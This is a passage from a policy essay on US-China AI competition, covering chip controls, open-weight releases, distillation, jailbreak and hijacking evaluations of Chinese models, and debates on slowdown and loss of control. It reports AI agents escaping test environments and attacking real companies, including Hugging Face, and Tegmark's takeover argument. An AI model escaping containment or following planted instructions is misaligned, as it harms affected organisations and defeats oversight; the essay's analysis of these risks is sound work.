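Chinese models appear to be only months behind American ones, even if the United States has five times as much computing power. Recorded Future (2025), a security research company, put the lag at three to six months in May 2025. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average between 2023 and the start of 2026. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the lag was at least several months. That July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the American frontier.

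Public comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners at first, and it says Chinese developers are also starting to keep their best models private. The gap between American and Chinese models could therefore be larger or smaller than it looks.

A big difference in chips can mean a short delay because training runs grow so fast. McGuire says that the computation in a frontier run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. If better methods multiply that by the 1.68 a year that Amodei's team measured, a developer's effective computing power grows about sevenfold a year. If a Chinese developer has 1/*r* of its American rival's computing power and both grow at this rate, the Chinese developer will reach its rival's current position after log *r* / log 7.06 years.

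| American advantage in computing power | Chinese delay |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months |
| 5 times | 10 months |
| 11 times | 15 months |
| 25 times | 20 months |

This calculation is rough, but its results are sensible. The present fivefold advantage would produce a delay slightly longer than the seven-month average. An elevenfold advantage would produce a delay within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks tighter controls could achieve. If growth slowed, the same advantage would produce a longer delay.

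A country's total number of chips also matters less as long as one company can get enough to train its own model. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that OpenAI used about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, and cites estimates that a frontier model could take millions by 2030. ChinaTalk's second article estimates that China has about 128,000 H100s for all its training and research. China can assemble that many, but it would struggle to devote millions to a single model. Chinese developers can also catch up more cheaply by learning from published research and by distillation.

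Having fewer chips also limits what a country can do with a finished model. Amodei's "country of geniuses" needs enough chips to run millions of copies of a model. If China had an equally good model but a fifth of the computing power, it could run only about a fifth as many copies at the same speed. Tests that compare one copy of each model don't measure this difference.

### What the controls cost

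Opponents argue that the controls force Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Kyle Chan told a House committee that limits on computing power and capital, together with Beijing's priorities, have led China's AI industry to concentrate on efficient models, wide adoption and machines that act in the physical world. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes developers adapting their models to run on Chinese chips and beginning to train some models on them too. If efficiency and adoption matter more than having the best model, the controls may have pushed China towards a better strategy.

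Anthropic replies that efficient methods get more out of each chip but don't replace chips, so a rival with more chips can use the same methods and stay ahead. Researchers also need chips to find these methods, because they have to run many experiments. The reply is convincing when the methods become public, as DeepSeek's did. It is weaker if Chinese developers keep their methods secret, or if larger models stop being much better than smaller ones.

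The controls also give Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. Bernstein, an investment research firm, forecasts that Chinese production capacity will exceed Chinese demand by 2028, Forkast reports. Epoch AI describes how these customers could help Huawei improve its software, which is much less mature than Nvidia's. Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips use Huawei's and find faults in the software, which Huawei's engineers can then fix.

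Bernstein's forecast compares Chinese production with what Chinese customers will buy, while Epoch AI's compares it with Nvidia's output, so the two don't contradict each other. China could supply its own market and still have far less computing power than the United States. IFP also argues that Beijing would guarantee sales for Chinese chipmakers whatever Washington did. Beijing's treatment of the H20 and H200 supports this.

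Much of the evidence for Huawei's weakness concerns the controls on memory and chipmaking machines, which limit what China can make. A ban on selling finished chips to China increases demand for Chinese chips. The United States could therefore sell Nvidia chips to China and still withhold the machines. IFP objects that Huawei can't meet Chinese demand, so American chips would mostly add to China's computing power instead of replacing Huawei's chips. That is probably right for the next few years, but less certain after that.

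The choice then depends on when powerful AI will arrive. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that technologies like electricity took decades to change economies and armies. A similar delay with AI would give China time to build a chip industry that American controls can't reach. Ding also points out that Amodei's predicted date keeps moving, and he is right that forecasts of imminent AI have often been wrong. But unlike those earlier technologies, AI has begun to help invent its own successors, so Ding's historical examples are a better guide to how fast armies will adopt AI than to how fast it will advance.

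American companies lose sales as well. McGuire says that Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls. Its chief executive said in May 2026 that it had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, according to Forkast, although it later sold some H200s there. The immediate loss is smaller than these sales suggest, because Nvidia can't make enough chips to meet demand. IFP points out that H200s use memory and factory capacity that could go into newer chips for American customers. The loss will grow if the shortage ends, or if a generation of Chinese programmers learns to work without Nvidia's software.

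The most painful consequence of the controls has been China's retaliation. In December 2024, the day after the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have military and electronic uses. China also refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, weapons and chipmaking equipment. It restricted exports of seven of them in April 2025 in response to American tariffs, and some carmakers soon ran short of magnets. That October it announced much broader rare-earth controls, days after the United States had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Both governments then suspended these last two measures as part of a truce.

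Supporters of the controls can reply that China also used rare earths against tariffs, so selling it chips wouldn't remove the threat. Cutting off rare earths also encourages the United States to produce its own, just as chip controls encourage China to make its own chips. But new mines and refineries take years to build. Until they are ready, Beijing can withhold rare earths to pressure Washington into dropping some of its tighter chip controls, as it did in 2025.

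### Amodei's forecasts and how to test them

Amodei's January 2025 forecasts had a mixed record by December 2026. He was right that Chinese chips wouldn't compete with American ones any time soon. He was probably also right that several American companies would have millions of chips, at least if they are counted in H100 equivalents, since the United States has about 15 million of those in total.

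Whether China has "millions of chips" depends on how one counts. Chinese customers had bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, but together those have the calculating speed of only about 224,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100s is spread across many companies, which use much of it to serve customers. No single Chinese project seems to have as many chips as Amodei had in mind.

His forecast about competition was less accurate. He thought several companies could make good reasoning models in early 2025 only because the method was new and still cheap, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending rose. Eighteen months later, Kimi K3 was close to the best American models. He also expected the difference in chips between DeepSeek and the major American developers to "grow greatly" in the next generation of data centres. Figures for DeepSeek alone are not available,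 but the AI Futures Project expects China's share of the world's computing power to stay about the same through 2027.

Anthropic blames smuggling, rented data centres and distillation for the narrow gap between American and Chinese models. These have surely helped China, but this explanation makes the case for controls hard to test. Unless supporters predict the effect of the controls in advance, they can say the controls work if China falls behind and blame loopholes if it keeps up.

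The coming year is a good time to test whether chip controls keep China behind. The new rule restricts renting computing power, Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s, and Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory should be gone. If Amodei is right and officials enforce the rules, Chinese developers should take longer to match each major American model, with the delay exceeding a year by the end of 2027. If they still catch up within about six months with a tenth of the computing power, frontier AI needs far fewer chips than he believes. If they keep up because they have obtained millions of advanced chips anyway, he is right that chips matter but wrong that controls can keep them out of China.

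To tell these outcomes apart, researchers would need to know how much computing power Chinese developers use. Requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, as ChinaTalk recommends, would help. Researchers should also compare the models on new tasks, because a model trained on another's answers may do better on familiar tests than on unfamiliar work. And they should measure how long a Chinese developer takes to match a particular American model rather than the gap on a given day, because that gap would shrink if American companies slowed down for safety.

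## Whether open models and papers help or harm security

Chinese developers can partly make up for their shortage of chips by learning from others' work. They read American papers, download published American models and, according to the US government, train their own models on the answers of closed American ones. Openness also matters for security because criminals can download a published model as easily as foreign laboratories can.

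### Papers, weights and paid access

Arguments about openness often run together three practices that give a rival quite different things.

| | What a rival gets | What the rival still needs | Can the owner withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing research | A method | Chips, data and engineers to apply it | No |
| Releasing weights | A finished model, which the rival can retrain | Enough chips to run it | No, though the owner can withhold the next version |
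| Selling access to a closed model | Answers | An account, and a way past any checks | Yes, except for answers already given |

A paper is most useful to a laboratory that already has chips and engineers, and China has many such laboratories. A criminal gang gains far more from published weights than from a paper, because someone else has already paid for the training. The Chinese army would gain less from an American open model than a gang would, since Chinese developers are only months behind and publish strong models of their own. Li's defence of university research is mainly about papers, and Ng's argument about influence is about weights, so a reader can agree with Li and still want to keep the most capable models closed.

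Developers also have options between fully open and fully closed release. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) suggest giving vetted researchers access first, or limiting downloads to approved users. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that publishes the GLM models. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a closed model later but can't undo an open release. A developer who is unsure about a model therefore has a good reason to wait.

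### How well safeguards hold

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, compared three open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model answers when it should refuse, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

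TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that the testers ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights. The results therefore show how the models behave when people run them themselves, and DeepSeek's own service might behave differently. They are also better evidence about DeepSeek than about openness, because one of the American models tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss, has open weights too, and NIST gives only a combined figure for the American models. The compliance rate doesn't measure how much help a criminal would get, since a model can comply with a request and still give a useless answer.

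The evaluation also had a political purpose. The White House's AI Action Plan had ordered it, and the commerce secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. This is a reason to look closely at which comparisons the testers chose, though a gap as wide as 94% to 8% would be hard to explain away.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better the following summer. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers sent the model 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking, both as written and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. But it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, with no malicious purpose stated. It also answered sensitive biology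 questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

CAISI calls these results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The testers tried only different wordings, while anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can alter it to remove its refusals. They also tested the American models with the extra filters their companies add, but GLM-5.2 without any. This fairly reflects what users would encounter, but it doesn't show which company trained its model better. The biology test scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

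In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which tested a stronger open model from Moonshot AI. In one test, K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. Another test used 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on the target, while the best American models managed it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks in either test.

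UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended organisations on its own once someone had given it access to their network and told it to attack. They tested K3 on a simulated network with no defenders and didn't penalise it for setting off alarms, so it would probably do worse against a real company. They also ran only a few evaluations.

K3's score looks less reassuring given that the American scores come from versions with their filters switched off, which ordinary customers can't buy. K3 could easily be more useful to a criminal than a stronger American model, because nobody can take K3 away, while the American model may refuse the request and its owner may close the account.

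Criminals use open models. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against treating this as evidence of safety, because the world may learn only after a model's release that it was too dangerous. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that how much risk open models add to the risk from closed ones is also uncertain.

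Openness is less obviously connected to loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave that danger off their list because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. Ding and Anderson report that K3 broke out of a UK AISI test environment, but closed American models have done the same and gone on to attack real companies. Open and closed models would differ in how easily a fault could be fixed afterwards. The owner of a closed model can correct it for every customer at once, while a correction to an open model works only where users install it.

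### Scrutiny, research and use abroad

Anyone with enough chips can check a developer's claims about an open model, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. It downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers rather than Z.AI's. Z.AI had said that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The testers found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test they had written themselves, so no model could have seen the answers. Independent checks of a closed model depend much more on what its owner allows.

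Safety researchers need open models too. Some study the calculations inside a model to learn why it behaves as it does, which they can't do by sending it questions over the internet. Research on safeguards that survive retraining also requires a model that people can retrain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists safety research and decentralised power among the benefits of open weights, but warns of their greater potential for misuse. Researchers can't reproduce a model's training from its weights alone. They also need its data and code, which most developers of "open" models don't release.

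Much of this research now uses Chinese models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined which models appear in research papers on language models. In 2026, 44% of papers that used a single model family used an open one, and 87% of those that used several families included at least one open family. In the single-family papers, Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-model use, and Alibaba's Qwen alone made up nearly half. If that 60.5% share holds for 2026, about a quarter of all single-family papers used a Chinese open model.

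These figures cover research, and businesses may choose differently. Downloads are a rougher guide, because many people who download a model never use it for anything important. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST, but from a low starting point.

Open models let people in countries without frontier laboratories adapt a model to a language that American companies neglect, keep hospital or government records on local computers, or work where the internet is unreliable. Some Indian businesses use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 to analyse the attack on it in July.

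Wide use also spreads a model's faults. NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. If thousands of companies build on one model that attackers can hijack, they all inherit the weakness. GLM-5.2's results suggest that a developer can fix much of this while keeping the model open.

### The distillation dispute of 2026

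Even when a model is closed, rivals can copy some of its abilities by training their own models on its answers. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported that rivals had done this without permission. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had conducted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts could have passed for busy customers.

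The US government took up the complaint in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science policy, accused mostly China-based groups of using proxy accounts to copy American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint warning that named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). Saying the government was likely aware of the extraction is a weaker charge than saying it directed it.

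Chinese officials called the accusation unfounded and said that distillation is common in the industry, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. The commerce ministry added that American companies had "extensively distilled Chinese models" (ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, citing Reuters). This reply leaves out that developers who publish their weights generally let others learn from them, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid Chinese companies to use Claude at all. The accusation is mainly about false accounts and broken contracts.

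It is less clear whether theft is also involved. Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?* cites legal specialists who doubt that a model's answers count as intellectual property. An American company could sue for breach of contract, but it would have trouble proving who was behind accounts that a middleman had opened.

It is also hard to tell how much China gained. The American agencies say that distillation greatly shortened the companies' development and cut their costs. Dean Ball is an executive at OpenAI, which has itself accused DeepSeek of distillation, but he thinks distillation may have helped earlier and isn't the main reason for China's recent progress. A few billion tokens are a tiny fraction of the trillions of words used to train a model, but they could still be unusually valuable because they show a strong model working through problems the copier chose.

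The dispute shows that closed models can be copied, because an answer that helps a paying customer also helps a competitor who wants to train on it. Several of the accused companies publish their models' weights, so an ability that a company in California sells behind safeguards can end up in a model that anyone can download. Keeping the weights private still slows copying, since the copier has to collect millions of answers, gets only an imitation of the model, and may lose its accounts.

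Selling a model to fewer customers slows copying further, because fewer people can question it. Anthropic said in September that since February it had disrupted more campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, which were aimed at models on general sale. It had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners. But restricting access also means fewer defenders and researchers benefit from a model.

### Chinese moves to restrict releases

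In 2026 some Chinese companies also became more careful about what they released. That spring Alibaba kept its best model private for the first time, apparently for business reasons, while DeepSeek and Moonshot AI continued to publish theirs (Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*). In August Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, then customers got access over the internet, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

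By November more Chinese companies had become cautious. Tencent removed some hacking abilities from its Hy4 model before releasing it, Moonshot AI did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba again withheld the weights of its newest flagship. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models' abilities in hacking, and soon in biology, "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm".

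China's government had meanwhile proposed controls of its own. Draft rules of 16 October would add 23 AI technologies to a list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. They would cover the core technology of any large model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on certain measures. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and cloud services. The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels* cites a source who expected Beijing to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

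The commerce ministry's draft proposes automatic licences for open-source releases, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm. The government could later stop issuing those licences. A temporary rule also already requires companies to register before they license a model's weights abroad, though Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) points out that the rule's scope is unsettled. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it could stop the flow of models without doing so now.

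These moves support one part of Ng's argument and weaken another. If Chinese companies publish less, American ones could win back developers by publishing more, as Ng has urged. But Ng also recommends open models to governments that fear being cut off, and compares them with Linux. Programmers in many countries can keep improving Linux if one contributor leaves, whereas very few organisations can train the next version of a frontier model, and Transpacifica says that Chinese laboratories supply nearly all of the up-to-date open ones. A government can keep a model it has downloaded, but its copy will fall behind if Beijing stops new releases.

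The Chinese companies' choices also suggest that American firms with closed models to sell are not the only ones that see a danger in openness. Z.AI and Moonshot AI built their reputations on open models. But the companies may have acted to please regulators, and Alibaba has commercial reasons for secrecy, so their caution is only moderate evidence that the danger is real.

### The point at which open release fails

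Ng supports open models because he thinks they do far more good than harm and that defenders gain most in the long run. These reasons would not justify releasing a model if its only safeguard is refusing harmful requests, and attackers can remove that safeguard and do very serious harm before defenders can respond.

Tse and colleagues reach a similar limit from the perspective of a company that publishes weights. They would judge a model by what a skilled and well-funded group could get out of it after removing its safeguards, rather than by how it behaves at release, so the limit for an open model should be lower than for a closed one. They compare the resulting danger with a society's ability to withstand it, so the same model could be too dangerous one year and acceptable the next. They give no single number for this.

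For hacking, the evidence puts the limit for open release between Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview. K3 can damage small organisations with poor defences, but it failed every time at the most serious kind of attack, at which the best closed models succeed about half the time. Ng accepts that the period before defenders fix their software is dangerous, so his own argument supports a delay before anyone publishes the weights of a model like Mythos. It doesn't support permanent secrecy, because the model becomes less dangerous once defenders have used it to fix the flaws it can find. Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 followed this pattern, though hospitals and small businesses that update their software late would need a longer delay than large companies.

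The limit on open release is stricter in biology, because new vaccines and treatments take far longer than software repairs. Ng wants models to refuse to help make weapons capable of mass killing, but the developer of an open model can't guarantee this, because users can remove its refusals. Open release would therefore fail by Ng's own standard once a model without refusals could guide someone without specialist training through most of the work of making such a weapon. A short delay before release wouldn't solve the problem. Developers might still publish a model that had never learned the dangerous material, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends research on choosing training data for this purpose. Current methods of removing such knowledge from a finished model often fail when someone retrains it.

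Comparing each new model only with those already available could hide the moment when developers cross either limit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that when this approach counts only the risk each release adds, small additions can accumulate into a large one. Each release then makes the next look harmless by comparison. A fixed test of what a model can do without its safeguards would avoid this, but CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its built-in refusals intact and didn't check whether its biology answers were right. Its results therefore don't show how close the best open models are to the limit in biology.

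Few research papers come near either limit, because a paper on how to train models doesn't give anyone a working weapon. The exceptions would be papers that serve as instructions, such as a detailed account of how to make a virus deadlier. The case for closing some models is therefore a poor reason to restrict the university research that Li defends.

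## Whether a lead makes cooperation with China easier

Tighter chip controls and more caution about open models could lengthen the American lead. But a Chinese developer might still lose control of a powerful system a year or two after an American company had built one safely. The United States therefore has a reason to want an agreement with Beijing however far ahead it is. Anthropic thinks a large lead would help the United States get that agreement. The physicist Max Tegmark thinks the race to build such a lead would leave neither country in control.

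### Anthropic's argument

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic wrote that the prospects for productive engagement with China "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". The argument starts from Amodei's view that companies and governments take less care in a close race, so a long lead would let the Americans be more careful. The lead would also make the United States a more attractive partner, so more countries would adopt its technology and join the coalition that sets the rules. Washington could then use its stronger position to win Beijing's cooperation.

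Some people outside the AI companies agree. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to extend its lead so that it has more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. They are less sure than Amodei about slowing down, and say they don't know whether it would do more good than harm.

A lead could make American companies more careful by easing the pressure of a close race, but that doesn't explain why China would agree to anything. For that, Anthropic relies on leverage, which works only if Beijing would be better off with the deal than without it. A joint slowdown is least attractive to the country that is behind, because it preserves the gap. A country far ahead also has less immediate need for an agreement, since its rival can't yet build the systems the agreement would cover.

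The history of nuclear weapons offers little support for Anthropic's claim. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy and offered to give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. Falcucci notes in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, that Amodei's September essay mentions the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Those talks began in 1969, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in long-range missiles. Anthropic could reply that American work on missile defence gave Moscow a reason to negotiate limits on it, so an advantage in one technology may have helped. But the overall balance was nearly even when the two governments made their first major deal.

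### Tegmark's argument

In October 2024, the month Amodei proposed an entente of democracies, Tegmark replied with *The Hopium Wars: The AGI Entente Delusion*. He argued that if the West races to build AGI, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. He thought developers were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the country that built it first would lose control of it. The AI could then take power from every government, including that country's own. Tegmark called this a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

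He was pessimistic because most alignment work had trained language models not to say bad things, which might only teach a model to hide its goals. He also expected the first AGI to combine language models with memory, software and other tools, and thought research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He argued that a company with a plan would have no good reason to keep it secret, because if it lost the race, it would want the winner to stay in control of its AGI.

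Tegmark wanted countries to concentrate on "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use for specific goals, such as designing drugs or driving cars. Each country would set national safety standards, as it does for medicines and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its makers could show in numbers that it was safe. For comparison, he said approved jet engines fail less than once per million hours. Once the United States and China had such standards, they would have an incentive to align them and to press other countries to follow. He thought both would gain far more from tool AI than from dominating the other.

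Tegmark and Amodei both believe that an AI smarter than people could take over. As Tegmark recognized, they disagree about whether developers can prevent it. Amodei expects careful developers to succeed, but Tegmark thought it highly unlikely that they would learn how in time. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that he believed safe AI was possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". If Tegmark is right, a lead is useful only for delaying the arrival of such an AI, whereas if Amodei is right, it also affects which governments end up with the technology. A reader who commented on Tegmark's essay suggested that the two may also disagree about whether lasting authoritarianism would be as bad or as likely as loss of control.

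The evidence since 2024 doesn't settle the dispute. The attack on Hugging Face shows that developers can't yet reliably control their agents, but they may still learn to. Amodei has moved some way towards Tegmark. In 2024 he proposed an entente in which democracies would scale up quickly, and he now wants them to slow down. But he would let companies keep building more capable systems while they learn to control them, whereas Tegmark would make them wait until they can.

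Under his alternative, Tegmark expected each government to hold back out of self-interest, which would require little trust between them. That works if both are convinced that nobody can control AGI, but a government that believed its own engineers could control it would be tempted to continue in secret. It has also become harder to say what counts as a tool. OpenAI's agents had been given a specific task when they attacked Hugging Face. By Tegmark's definition, they were tools only as long as people could control them, and a regulator would need to know in advance whether people could.

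### The pacing plan and its terms for China

In January 2026, Amodei still thought a slowdown was essentially impossible, because autocracies would keep going if democracies held back. Le Grand Continent's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026) contrasts that view with the plan he published on 12 September. The plan has three steps, which he says don't have to happen strictly in order.

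The plan's first step is for each frontier company to embed evaluators from an outside organisation such as METR, with continuing access like an employee's. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company was keeping its safety promises, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. He committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for its competitors, and asked governments to require it of the others. In a CBS interview the next day, he suggested that the evaluators could say how fast a company could go before they could no longer keep up. According to 龙, in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, he thought this might help determine a speed limit.

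Next, frontier companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei said that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set standards voluntarily without waiting for legislation, because passing laws takes time and AI is advancing quickly.

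Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei warned that if the United States sharply limited its own AI because it trusted China to do the same, and China didn't, China could gain a geopolitical advantage. *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that he therefore insisted on rigorous verification, and that in the near term he wanted any global slowdown to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies. He told CBS that he didn't know whether a shared speed limit was possible, because the military advantage of being ahead was so great, but that countries should try.

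Until there is such an agreement, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. He would protect that lead by guarding model weights against theft, in addition to his usual measures on chips and distillation. But an agreement would require China to accept inspections and a slower pace while the United States kept it behind and continued to restrict its supply of chips.

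Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for checking whether companies keep to a slower pace. Evaluators could do this in California, but an agreement with China would also need checks in Hangzhou and Beijing. If foreign evaluators had employee-level access at DeepSeek, China would presumably want the same for its own people at Anthropic. That access would show them the methods that Amodei wants to keep from Chinese companies.

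Counting chips and measuring how companies use them would expose fewer secrets. But Chinese companies would have to declare smuggled chips, which they might then expect to lose. Washington could offer an amnesty, but that would reward the smuggling it is trying to stop. Fist and colleagues want governments to speed up work on verification technologies for parties that don't trust each other, which suggests that suitable tools may not be ready when negotiators need them.

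Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, is mainly about American law. He proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", and pacing more generally. In recursive self-improvement, AI designs the next generation of AI, which then does the same. He also reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps across the industry.

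By late November, one company had started the first step, and the second had become an outline for legislation. The third still depended on Washington and Beijing, but American rules could help with it. Washington can't give Beijing convincing evidence that American companies have slowed down unless it can check what they are doing.

### How much time a lead can buy

If American companies halved their pace while Chinese companies continued as before, the Chinese companies would make a month of normal-pace progress each month and the American companies half a month. The American lead would therefore shrink by half a month each month, so a 12-month lead would last 24 months and a 4-month lead would last 8.

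Only half of that is extra time. In 24 months at half pace, American companies make the progress that would normally take them 12, so they gain 12 months for safety work. If they stopped completely, the 12-month lead would run out after 12 months, and all 12 would be extra. If they slowed by a quarter, the lead would last 48 months, but they would make 36 months of progress, so they would again gain 12. As long as Chinese companies keep their normal pace, the extra time equals the length of the lead, however much American companies slow down.

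Amodei wants an extra year or two. Without China's cooperation, American companies would need a lead of 12 to 24 months to get that time, and they would have to give up the whole lead. Anthropic believes tighter controls could produce a lead that long, but the current lead appears to be several months. A slowdown that began now would therefore provide too little time unless China slowed down too.

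Chinese developers might also change their pace in response. If American companies work at a fraction *s* of the normal pace and Chinese companies at a fraction *f*, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(*f* − *s*) months. The table assumes that American companies halve their pace.

| Response of Chinese developers | Their pace | A 12-month lead lasts | A 4-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| They continue as before | 100% | 24 months | 8 months |
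| They speed up to overtake | 125% | 16 months | about 5 months |
| They slow because they have less to copy | 75% | 48 months | 16 months |
| They match the American slowdown | 50% | as long as both keep to it | as long as both keep to it |

Chinese companies might speed up by moving chips from serving customers to training new models, or Beijing might spend more if it saw a chance to take the lead. In that case, a 12-month lead would give only 8 months of extra time.

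The third row of the table assumes that half of China's progress comes from distillation and other ways of learning from new American models, so if American progress slows by half, Chinese progress slows by a quarter. A 12-month lead would then give 24 months. *America First*, a newsletter essay, similarly suggests that coordination among American companies would probably slow open models elsewhere too. The essay calls this speculation, and nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from American models well enough to rely on the figure of half.

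If Washington stopped this copying completely, the same Chinese companies would immediately drop to half pace and couldn't close the gap while American companies also worked at half pace. But their pace would no longer fall when the Americans slowed down. The Chinese companies might also find other ways to make progress, so the benefit could be smaller than calculated.

*America First* also considers whether companies could delay public releases without slowing their internal work as much. A delay would give rivals less to copy and help preserve the lead. But it would do little about the danger that prompted Amodei's plan, because OpenAI's agents escaped during the company's own tests.

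The United States would also have difficulty using the same lead both as leverage and as time for safety work. After a year at half pace against a rival that hasn't slowed, a 12-month lead shrinks to 6 months. If Anthropic is right that a large lead gives Washington leverage, American negotiators lose some of it with every month that their companies slow down for safety. They would do better to seek an agreement before the slowdown than near the end of it. The United States could instead keep the lead as leverage, but its companies would have to continue at full speed in the meantime.

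### Reactions in Beijing and Washington

The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook". According to Reuters' *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, the newspaper's editorial claimed that he wanted to hold back China's AI and "exclude China from the global AI governance system". It added that excluding China would make loss of control more likely. HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展 環時：美國「科技右翼」端出冷戰劇本* summarises the newspaper's main complaint, that Amodei would first widen the gap by cutting off supplies and only then negotiate a conditional joint slowdown.

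That describes fairly accurately the order in which Amodei would like things to happen. The charge of exclusion is less fair, since he tries to include China in the third step of his plan. But he proposes to include it on terms that protect the American lead, and some American critics understood him the same way. Shultz wrote that Amodei denied agitating for an AI Cold War while doing exactly that.

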